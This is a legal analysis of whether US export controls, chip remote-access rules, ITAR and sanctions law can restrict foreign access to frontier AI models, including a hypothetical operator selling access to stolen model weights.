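Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS inform a person that specific exports, reexports or transfers need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

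Both provisions allow Commerce to add a license requirement to an act that the export rules already cover, but neither changes what counts as an export. The order could therefore reach Anthropic's foreign customers only if answering their queries counts as exporting or releasing the model.

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign person in the world, including Legion's Canadian developers and any French engineer on Anthropic's staff. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

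Commerce has a reasonable answer to part of this. The provision refers to a risk of diversion, and diversion can start in a friendly country. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Toronto, and if Anthropic could not detect that, a license requirement for China alone would accomplish little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis.

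However, BIS could use that argument to require a worldwide license for almost any product, by private letter and without naming a suspect buyer, because almost anything useful to an intelligence service can be resold. In practice BIS has used these letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters that required American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to get licenses for dealings with specific parties. Even the broader letter that Nvidia received in April 2025 concerned exports of one chip, the H20, to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result.

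Section 4817 has no such list of countries, so it could better support the order's worldwide reach. It is weaker on the choice of technology, because its controls apply to emerging and foundational technologies that the government identifies through an interagency process. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because an is-informed letter doesn't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't establish that anyone had identified frontier AI models under section 4817. The government might have done so earlier, though Kessler did not mention it.

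Legion would still have had a hard case. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions under ECRA. The statute also exempts most of Commerce's work under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. A judge would be reluctant to second-guess officials about how dangerous a jailbreak is. A challenger would do better to contest the meaning of "release", because it is a legal question on which BIS has published its own views.

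### Whether using a model releases it

The case for the order starts from the purpose of export controls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless points out that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and argues that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a bank needs the flaws that Mythos would find in the bank's software. It has no particular need for the weights, since it would then have to find chips to run them.

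There is also a textual argument for treating access as an export. An engineer who answers a foreigner's questions over the telephone can release technology without handing over a document. Reddie observes that, on the deemed-export theory, access to a model becomes analogous to sharing controlled technical knowledge. But the engineer releases only what they say, not everything they know. Similarly, a customer who asks Fable to fix a spreadsheet has not received Fable. The analogy supports controls on particular answers, which would need a license only if they contained controlled technology.

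On the other side, BIS took the position in 2016 that theoretical or potential access reveals nothing and so is not a release. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable, reasoning that a user sees only the model's answer and none of the weights, design or source code. The order required a license before Anthropic let a foreign person type the first question. At that point access is still potential, even if a later answer might reveal something.

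Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI and chip controls, does not oppose strict controls. But McGuire, who had not seen the letter, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that it was unclear how the rules fit together to cover API access, though there were probably ways to do it. McGuire also recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule out of concern for business in the United States.

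The theory also conflicts with the rule on published material. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have argued that Fable was outside the EAR because it was already widely available. Ordinarily that argument would fail, since Anthropic has never given the public a copy of the model. But if letting someone query a model releases it to them, Anthropic had already released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and the EAR treat technology as published when anyone can subscribe to it without restriction. Commerce could reply that the definition also requires that there be no restrictions on further dissemination, and subscribers cannot pass the model on. That reply is sound, but subscribers cannot pass the model on because they never received it, which is awkward for the theory that a query releases the model. The argument would not apply to Mythos, which Anthropic had never opened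 to the public.

### Distillation and object code

The best argument for treating access as release is that a determined user can copy much of what a model can do from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and uses the replies to train its own model, the "student". Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce what the teacher wrote. The student learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of questions the developer asked, but it does not reconstruct the teacher's weights. It may have a different design and be much smaller.

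According to Compliance Hub's *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon*, Anthropic told the Senate that operators tied to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run 28.8 million conversations through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 1,150 per account. If each conversation had returned a thousand words, the total would be roughly 170 gigabytes of text, about a sixth the size of a one-terabyte model.

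Officials may also have been worried about distillation in June. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Commerce could fit distillation into the text of the EAR fairly well. The EAR's definition of "release" covers visual "or other inspection" that reveals technology. Asking a model millions of carefully chosen questions is arguably a form of inspection, and if a student model trained on the answers performs nearly as well as its teacher, that suggests the inspection revealed something.

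Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With enough effort, an engineer can turn object code, the version of a program that machines run, back into something like its source code. BIS knows this but still excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, so an American company may give a French employee in California a controlled program in object code without a license for that release. If giving someone the whole program does not count as releasing the source code they might extract from it, then letting someone query a model should not count as releasing the model just because distillation is possible.

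The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States. It is less useful for users abroad, because emailing object code to France is an export of software, regardless of what the recipient can learn from it. Commerce could also say that weights are technology and not object code, since BIS placed them in the technology group of the control list. The comparison would then show only how BIS treats a different kind of item. It is still good evidence that BIS does not ordinarily treat the chance of later extraction as actual extraction.

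Distillation is also a problematic basis for controlling everybody, because someone who has twenty conversations a day with a model would need almost 4,000 years to reach 28.8 million. The argument might justify treating a distiller as having received technology at some point in a long campaign, though nobody could identify that point in advance. It doesn't justify treating Legion's developers as having received the model the first time they asked it for help with their code. On dangerous answers, Rozenshtein similarly argues that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to stop particular misuse.

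The theory that access counts as an export is probably wrong under the present definitions, because the EAR regulate items and the acts of sending or revealing them. Its supporters still have a strong case that access matters as much as possession. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let BIS control remote access, and both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power in June.

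### If the theory applied to the stolen copy

If a court nonetheless accepted it, each answer would be a dealing in the weights themselves, because the stolen weights are American and subject to the EAR in the host country. The kind of dealing would depend on where the customer is and, if the weights are technology, on the customer's nationality. The table assumes an operator in Malaysia, general-purpose weights that are EAR99, and the rules in force in December 2026.

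| Customer | What the answer would be | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company in China | Reexport to China | No |
| Indian engineer living in Kuala Lumpur | Deemed reexport to India | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | At most a transfer within the country | No |
| American company in the United States | Neither a reexport nor a transfer | No |
| Company on the Entity List, if its listing covers all items | Reexport, or a transfer if it is in Malaysia | Yes |
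| Military-intelligence user in a country the rule covers | Reexport | Yes, if the operator knows who the user is |
| Customer in Cuba | Reexport to Cuba | Generally yes |

Treating access as an export turns most of the operator's foreign sales into reexports, but this has limited effect because a reexport needs a license only if some rule requires one, and no rule does for EAR99 weights going to ordinary companies. The operator could therefore serve most businesses in China without a license, even though Commerce had stopped Anthropic from serving Canadians.

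The result would have been different while ECCN 4E091 was in effect. If a closed model met the entry's terms, both the operator and the American laboratory that built the model would have needed a license for practically every customer in another country, at least on paper. Commerce never claimed this, and Mayer Brown notes that the rule creating the entry controlled weights, not models.

The theory has serious consequences where the table shows that a license is needed. On the ordinary reading, an operator that sells answers to a customer in Cuba has sent only text. If the answers release the model, the operator has reexported American technology without a license, which is an export violation connected with the weights. General Prohibition Ten might then apply to the operator's continued use of the weights, and to a cloud company that stores them knowing about the Cuban account. A single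 sale could supply the violation that is missing when thieves copy the weights out for an ordinary company. But no unlawful copy ever reached Cuba, so BIS would have to attach the violation to the only candidate, the file on the operator's server, and treat a file that never moved as an unlawfully reexported item.

#### Whom a letter binds

The June 12 letter imposed its license requirement on Anthropic. If thieves had stolen Fable 5's weights on June 20 and sold them to a company in Malaysia, the requirement would not have applied to that company, because BIS had not informed the company of it.

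BIS could write to the operator. Section 744.22 covers not only exports but also reexports and transfers within a country, which foreign companies can carry out. A letter requiring a license for any reexport of the stolen weights would clearly bar the operator from sending a second copy to Brazil without one. It would bar the operator from answering customers in Brazil only if remote access to the model counts as a release of the weights.

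The operator would also have less reason to obey. Anthropic switched off its models within hours because it is an American company with a large business at stake and has to keep dealing with officials. An operator that bought stolen weights might ignore the letter and keep its API open, and BIS would then have to turn to the operator's suppliers.

A letter like the one of June 12 could even help someone selling access to a stolen model. If a stolen copy of Fable had been on sale in Malaysia that month, foreign customers who had lost access to Anthropic's version could have bought the same capability there. Hoefer distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere from controlling it only because it has a sensitive capability. Under the first test, restricting Anthropic would have made little sense once the stolen copy was on the market. Under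 the second, the restriction would still have applied, and foreign customers would have moved to the seller that ignores American law.

### The state of the theory after June

BIS has not adopted the access theory in any published rule, including the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. According to the National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. The cloud opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30.

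Commerce has not disowned the theory that access is an export. Lutnick lifted the license requirement because Anthropic had given undertakings, and he did not concede that the department had lacked the power to impose it. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in July that BIS could still restrict the spread of models whose developers stay out of the government's voluntary pre-release testing program. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern and put them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet permanently classified. Developers would then know which models are covered, but the criteria would not settle whether a foreign customer's query is an export.

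If BIS tried to punish the operator solely for serving the model's answers, the operator could argue that it had no fair notice. American courts are reluctant to uphold penalties for conduct that an agency's public guidance treated as lawful, and BIS has kept the opinions that make up this guidance on its website. The contrary view appears only in private letters to another company, and the department has since withdrawn those letters. A judge will have little sympathy for an operator that deals in stolen weights, but any honest cloud company could make the same argument about notice.

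## Controlling the chips on which the model runs

BIS can restrict the operator's business without deciding whether a query exports a model, because the operator needs advanced chips to answer queries. Most of these chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are. A license requirement that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers these chips when a data center abroad uses them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement is the same whether the model on the chips is stolen, licensed or free to download.

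The rule mainly targets chip rental. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies got about a fifth of their AI computing power by using chips remotely. Counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at about a third, the equivalent of 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. But ChinaTalk also points out that offering a stolen model to many customers takes a lot of computing power, and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover large services of that kind.

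### What section 744.24 requires

Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports or reexports a covered item, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a license if they know that it is destined for a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a single chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The covered items are advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The companies are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia and Iran.

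The license requirement covers data centers in any foreign country. No license exception applies, and BIS decides applications case by case. A foreign server maker that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the usual threshold for American content, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

Access can be direct or indirect. A company in Shenzhen has direct access if it rents the chips itself. It has indirect access if a broker in Dubai rents a thousand chips in Malaysia and lets the company use them. The section covers indirect access too, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" the Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are.

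BIS also expects a seller of chips to obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and keep records of it. This includes whether persons from the listed countries own or control any of the customers. According to the National Law Review, the preamble explains that the question about control is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

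This presumption may hurt the operator more than any other part of the rule. A company with stolen weights has good reason to avoid outside scrutiny, but a chip distributor must treat a customer's failure to answer questions as a warning. The operator could give false answers, and a distributor with no reason to doubt them would probably not have the required knowledge, but lying to obtain controlled goods is itself a violation.

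Sellers that ship without a license must also notify recipients that using the chips later for restricted computing needs BIS's authorization. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes this duty, which is in section 744.24(e). An operator that has received the notice would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know about the rule.

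### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The National Law Review puts the H100 at 15,832. At that rating, the 758th chip brings the total to 12,000,656 TPP and crosses the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the operator would cross it with the 95th server. With Nvidia's newer chips, it would take 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

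The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new figure. However, the old limit applied to shipments to a customer, while the new one applies to what restricted companies can use at any time. WilmerHale still calls the new threshold "notably low" and expects more companies to cross it.

A business that only runs a model can do a fair amount with 12 million TPP. The model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte when each weight is stored in one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 chips and in practice two servers of eight. An operator that keeps 94 servers for Chinese companies stays below the threshold and can run 47 copies, each of which can answer many customers at once. If the model were four times as large, the operator could run about a dozen copies. A small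 reseller can therefore do substantial business with Chinese companies before section 744.24 applies, but one that wants to compete with the American laboratories for the Chinese market probably cannot stay below the threshold.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings that work together. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if their only link is digital. Suppose the operator has 400 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Batam, Indonesia, all for Chinese companies. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites share traffic, the total is about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries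 separate from the rest.

### Chips that are already in place

Most export rules are of little use once the goods have arrived, but BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even though nothing has moved. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the change, must get the license. WilmerHale notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

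Suppose the operator in the worked case starts with customers in Malaysia and India only, then signs a large contract with a company in Shenzhen in January 2027. From the day it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, it needs a license for the chips in its own building. If it goes ahead without one, it violates the EAR, and General Prohibition Ten then applies to the chips. The operator would break that prohibition by running the model on them, even though no export violation is connected with the weights in the worked case. A contractor who repairs the chips or a lender who finances them might also break it if they know what has happened.

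The position is less clear for a data center that was already over the threshold before the rule came out. Its use of the chips has not changed, so it is hard to identify a transfer. BIS says that to continue, such a data center must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, "or face future export restrictions". WilmerHale remarks that the rule does not identify which prohibition this license would give relief from. The natural reading is that BIS is threatening to cut off the data center's future supplies, not declaring the continued service a violation. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that the rule does not settle what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no license when the 90 days run out.

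### Whether selling answers counts as giving access

A company that rents chips plainly gets access to computing power. Whether section 744.24 applies to the worked case depends on whether a customer of the operator's API also gets access when the chips do work to produce its answer. The rule does not settle this. It leaves "remote access" undefined, as WilmerHale notes, and no passage that the law firms quote mentions APIs or the sale of a model's answers.

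The preamble comes closer. As Holland & Knight quotes it, a data center provides computing power "for" a Chinese company if it gives remote access to a customer from another country that is training models for the Chinese company or "providing SI models to" it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the government's current term for AI, under an executive order.) Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise concludes that a license is required when remote access is used to train or supply models that these companies receive.

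That passage fits an operator that rents its chips. The data center's customer is then the operator, a third-country company that provides a model to Chinese companies. The operator in the worked case owns its data center, so no customer stands between the data center and the Chinese companies. Still, it would be odd if a data center owner needed a license to rent chips to an operator with Chinese customers but not to serve those customers itself.

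Whether the passage covers API sales depends largely on what "providing" a model means. It could mean handing over the weights, which would leave API sales out. But people in the industry call a company that sells API access a model provider. BIS also says the rule is meant to prevent the use of such computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models, and serving a model through an API means running it.

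The rule's one exemption also suggests that the rule covers inference as well as training. A data center needs no license under section 744.24 if it provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank videos or suggest products, and the supplier reports this to BIS. These systems run models that have already been trained, so BIS would have had little need to exempt them if the rule covered only training. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so BIS evidently wanted to keep control over the use of generative models. The exemption doesn't show who must be running the model for the rule to apply, because an online retailer that rents chips typically runs its recommender itself.

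There are two serious arguments on the other side. First, the threshold measures the computing power a company can access, and an API customer controls no chips. It cannot, for example, run its own work on one overnight. Second, if receiving answers counts as access, a foreign data center that sells translation or customer-service software to many Chinese firms may need a license for its chips. BIS would probably have put such a far-reaching requirement in the text of the section. A preamble can help explain an unclear rule, but it cannot add a requirement to it.

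BIS would probably treat a large API business with Chinese companies as covered by the rule, and its preamble gives that reading fair support. An operator that wants to comply would be unwise to assume otherwise. A court could still decide that the text covers only customers who use the chips themselves.

If answers do count, someone has to measure them. Suppose the operator runs 2,000 H100s, about 31.7 million TPP, and 30 percent of the work is for Chinese companies. Their share is about 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold. But an API usually spreads every customer's queries over the same pool of chips, so one could say that the Chinese companies have access to all 31.7 million. Counting by share seems more sensible, since otherwise a single Chinese customer sending one query a day would put the whole pool over the limit. Counted that way, the operator would need a license once Chinese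 companies accounted for more than about 38 percent of the work.

### Three sets of customers

The separate license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The operator cannot use the exclusion for American recipients because it has no American parent. BIS says it will weigh, among other things, how well the host country enforces export controls and works with BIS. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules, which gives a host government its own reason to investigate the operator's business.

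According to *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, covered chips need a license for about 45 countries, including the five additions, regardless of the end user. The table compares Malaysia with a host country outside that group. The comparison assumes that selling answers counts as giving access, that BIS counts by share, and that no customer is on the Entity List or otherwise restricted.

| Operator's customers | Chips already installed in Malaysia | New chips for Malaysia | New chips for a host country outside the 45 |
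|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, above 12 million TPP | License needed if the operator crosses the threshold after the rule took effect; 90 days to obtain one if it was already above | License needed because of the country and the use | License needed because of the use |
| Chinese companies, below 12 million TPP | No license needed for serving them | License needed because of the country | Generally no license needed |
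| No customers from Macau or Group D:5 | No license needed | License needed because of the country | No license needed |

An operator with its chips already in place and no large Chinese business therefore needs no license from BIS until it wants to add chips or replace one that fails. Buying used chips from another company in Kuala Lumpur would still require a license, because the requirement covers transfers within Malaysia. Read literally, the requirement might also treat any change in a chip's use as a transfer. A Malaysian company that switched its servers from weather forecasting to selling access to a stolen model would then need a license even if all its customers were Malaysian. But BIS has described only a change to a *prohibited* use as a transfer, and running a model for Malaysians is not a prohibited use.

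The middle row has an exception, because an older control can apply below 12 million TPP. Since November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a license for advanced chips that are "for" a company headquartered in one of the listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that this holds even if the company is located elsewhere. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS added that chips are "for" such a company if it remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

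An operator with 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, that sells nearly all its capacity to one company in Shenzhen would be well below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading its supplier would have needed a license to ship the chips. BIS's wording refers to a single company as the main user, so ten Chinese customers with six percent each would probably not meet this test. BIS can also notify an individual supplier that specified items need a license because of the risk that they will end up in a restricted data center.

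A license is possible in each of these cases, at least in theory. BIS has published no factors for its review of data centers, and its recent record is discouraging. ChinaTalk cites a House disclosure that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without action. BIS seems very unlikely to license an operator that it knows is selling a stolen American model.

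### What stays out of reach

The rule does not control the weights. It removed their list entry, and section 744.24 applies the same way whichever model the chips run. If BIS refused the operator a license for more chips, the operator could keep the weights, continue running them for Indian or European customers, and send a copy to an ordinary company with chips in another country.

Those customers are the second gap, because section 744.24 covers companies tied to Macau and the Group D:5 countries. A Japanese bank, a Brazilian newspaper or a software firm in Texas can use any amount of the operator's computing power. The section apparently doesn't cover private individuals in China either, since it refers to companies, so the operator could sell them personal subscriptions unless BIS regarded these as a cover for business use.

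The rule also does not cover chips that are not subject to the EAR. However, BIS kept its worldwide direct product rule for advanced chips, so a foreign chip made with listed American technology is usually subject to the EAR. Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative for an operator that cannot buy American ones, but using them would bring it under BIS's May 2025 guidance. The operator could lawfully buy older or weaker chips that fall below the list's performance limits, but it would need more of them to do the same work.

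The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. ChinaTalk expects BIS to revisit this. The gap does little to help the operator, because a laboratory that found its stolen weights on a server in Virginia could go to an American court.

Weak enforcement may be the largest limit. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will apply the rule firmly and expects chips to keep reaching Chinese companies through harmless-looking intermediaries. It points to Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. An operator willing to buy stolen weights would presumably also buy chips from such a source.

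### Whether BIS had the power

For years BIS told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale says the November rule appears to expand BIS's power under ECRA, because BIS now seems to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, as well as the export of the chips. It adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate such services. Congress has not passed the bill. Jones Day says the United States now requires licenses based on services provided through the use of items.

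BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". Sending the chips to a Chinese company already required a license, and the new section covers the same chips when the company uses them remotely. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) takes a middle view, that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

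BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. The EAR have long made licenses depend on what the buyer will do with an item, and a seller who ships a thousand H100s to a data center that serves customers in Shenzhen is exporting a commodity for a known use. BIS has the same power over the shipment even though that use is a service.

BIS's case is weaker when the chips stay where they are and only the customers change. The EAR define a transfer to include a change in end use, which gives BIS some textual support. But a chip does the same arithmetic whether the customer is a bank in Kuala Lumpur or a bank in Shanghai. If a new customer is enough to change the chip's "end use", BIS can regulate almost any service that a company performs with American equipment by declaring some of the customers off limits. Congress left services out of ECRA's definition of an item, and a court might well think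 that this reading circumvents that limit.

BIS's claim about the past is the most doubtful. It says that section 744.23(a)(3) has always covered chips for a data center whose main remote user is a Chinese company, and it advises violators to disclose voluntarily. But the National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover such chips, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centers "contestable". BIS was also more lenient a few months earlier. Its May guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had, if they otherwise complied with the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

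For the operator, this dispute concerns the chips it bought before November 2026. If BIS is right, and one Chinese company was going to use most of the computing power, the supplier may have needed a license, and General Prohibition Ten may now cover the operator's use of the chips. The operator could reply that BIS's published advice suggested otherwise when the chips arrived. It could not make that argument about chips it bought after November 19 to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

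## Laws that do restrict services

Congress left services out of ECRA's definition of an item, but it has let other departments restrict them for decades. Americans need the State Department's approval before they help a foreign army maintain its missiles, and the Treasury can forbid them from selling a service to anyone in a given country. The government can also sanction a foreign company for profiting from secrets that someone else stole, without showing that anyone broke an export rule. The operator must also obey the law of its host country, which may define an export more broadly than the EAR.

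### Help with weapons

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "defense articles", the military goods on the United States Munitions List, and "defense services". Under eCFR's *Defense service*, the text in force in June 2026, a person furnishes a defense service by helping foreign persons design, repair, use or destroy a defense article, by giving them technical data that the ITAR control, or by training foreign forces.

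The ITAR can restrict a service even when no item is transferred. Suppose an American mechanic talks a foreign air force through the repair of a fighter engine by telephone. The air force already owns the engine and the manual, and the mechanic only explains what the manual contains. Under the EAR, it would be hard to argue that the mechanic had released any technology. Under the ITAR, the call is assistance in repairing a defense article, so the mechanic needs approval.

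If an American laboratory sold API access to a foreign air force and its model, instead of a mechanic, guided the crew through a repair, the State Department could argue that the laboratory had furnished assistance. It would not have to show that the crew had received the model or that any answer contained technical data. The laboratory might reasonably reply that it sold a general tool and did not know what the crew was asking, but the definition of a defense service does not mention knowledge.

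Most of the laboratory's business would still fall outside the rule, because work such as writing advertisements for a shipping company does not help anyone with a defense article. The training part of the definition is looser, since it extends to "military advice" and does not require a defense article. Staff officers who asked a model how to attack a port might therefore receive a defense service. Nobody seems to have tested that reading on a general chatbot.

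The rules on defense services are aimed at Americans. The U.S. State Department (2024) proposed widening the definition after looking for "activities of U.S. persons" that give foreigners a critical military or intelligence advantage and that the ITAR did not yet control. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the inclusion of help to foreign intelligence agencies a significant expansion and said the existing definition was murky in that area. The text in force in June 2026 does not contain the change.

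A foreign operator therefore needs no ITAR license merely to answer queries. An American engineer on its staff who adapts the stolen model for a foreign missile brigade probably needs one, in addition to any duty under section 744.6. The operator faces more legal risk from the rules on technical data because, as BIS noted in 2016, both the EAR and the ITAR control reexports and transfers by foreign persons. If the model had memorized a controlled American drawing of a missile part, and the operator's server sent the drawing to Shanghai, the State Department could treat that as an unapproved reexport.

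The weights of a general-purpose model are not a defense article, but a model trained specifically to guide a weapon could fall under the Munitions List. Exporting it would generally require approval for every destination, so stealing it for an ordinary Malaysian company would be an export violation even in December 2026.

### Bans on selling a service

The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), gives the President much wider powers. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block property and prohibit many kinds of transaction. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA covers foreign exchange and dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, as well as exports. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of the resulting sanctions.

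OFAC has used this power to restrict cloud computing. Its Russia sanctions forbid Americans to provide anyone in Russia with certain "cloud-based services", mainly those for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. If a Moscow factory uses an American company's design program over the internet, the company has not exported the program under BIS's 2014 opinion, but the OFAC ban still applies because it covers the service.

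The ban may no longer apply in full. According to the Associated Press' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), President Trump waived sanctions on Russia in the autumn of 2026 after a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin. Whatever the waiver covers, it is a policy decision, and OFAC still has the power to impose such a ban again.

The European Union has gone further and named AI models in its sanctions. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025), the member states adopted the package in October 2025. It added to Article 5n a ban on AI services that provide "access to models" or to platforms on which customers can train, fine-tune or run them, according to Chambers and Partners' *EU releases 19th sanctions package against Russia and Belarus*. The ban applies even to models that anyone can download, so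 it doesn't protect secrets or any particular model.

The EU also banned providing high-performance computing services, including access to GPUs, to the Russian government and Russian entities, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU adopts 19th sanctions package against Russia* (2025). The law firm Ashurst reports that the ban binds "EU persons" and took effect on November 25, 2025.

An operator incorporated in Germany would break this law by selling a Moscow company one month of API access. An operator in Malaysia with no European ties would not, although a French engineer on its staff might, because EU sanctions apply to EU citizens abroad. Because the law explicitly prohibits access, the EU did not have to decide whether querying a model counts as exporting its weights.

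The American ban binds Americans in much the same way, and OFAC has no general rule against selling model access to China. A foreign operator can still be liable under IEEPA if it causes an American to break a sanction. For example, it might rent servers from an American cloud company to run design software for the Moscow factory without telling the company. The operator would then have caused the American company to provide the banned service indirectly.

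Another use of IEEPA, Executive Order 13873, could apply to the operator's sales to Americans. It lets the government block information technology transactions that involve a foreign adversary. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is a poor basis for the June order against Anthropic, partly because it was designed for imports. But the operator's answers to customers in Texas are imports, so Commerce could plausibly use Executive Order 13873 to stop the American sales if a Chinese company owned the operator. It would not apply to an operator with no link to an adversary country.

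### The Berman Amendment

Unlike ECRA, IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit trade in "informational materials", directly or indirectly. This limit comes from the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994 so that Americans could exchange books and ideas even with countries under embargo. It covers these materials, including publications, films and news wire feeds, in any format or medium.

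A model's answer is text, so it seems to count as informational material. Legion LegalTech made this argument about Fable and its outputs when it sued over the June order, according to Harvard Law Review. The argument faced an obstacle because Commerce had relied on ECRA, and the Berman Amendment limits only IEEPA powers.

In a sanctions case, OFAC could point out that its regulations protect only materials that already exist in full at the time of the transaction, and that they exclude consulting. A model writes its answer after the customer asks a question, so using one resembles commissioning a report more than buying a book.

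This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The condition that the material already exist comes from OFAC, not the statute. A news wire subscriber also pays before anyone has written the stories, and OFAC makes an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines. But magazine subscribers all receive the same text, while a model generates text for one customer at a time.

Courts have sometimes read the amendment broadly. In September 2020, a federal judge in Washington blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok, partly because the ban indirectly regulated the videos people share on the app. A laboratory could similarly argue that a ban on API access indirectly regulates the model's answers. It would have a stronger case for a chatbot that explains history than for a model that operates a factory's machines, because the factory's owner is buying work more than information.

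### Sanctions for using stolen secrets

The laws described so far mostly concern what Americans may do for foreigners. Two other legal instruments deal with the operator's most obvious wrong, which is making money from a stolen file.

Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued under IEEPA in 2015, lets the Treasury block the property of people involved in serious cyberattacks. One clause also covers people who take no part in the attack but receive or use what the attackers stole.

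The version of that clause published in the Federal Register (2017) covered "trade secrets". In January 2025, President Biden changed this to "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information", according to the text on OFAC's website. He also lowered the required harm from a "significant threat" to a "threat". President Trump's June 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) limited the clause to foreign persons and made no other changes to it.

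The operator in the worked case fits these words closely. It is a foreign company that uses another company's confidential information abroad for profit, knowing that intruders copied the file out over a network. The Treasury would still have to determine, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, that the theft was reasonably likely to threaten national security, foreign policy, or the country's economic health or financial stability. That determination would not be difficult for a leading closed model.

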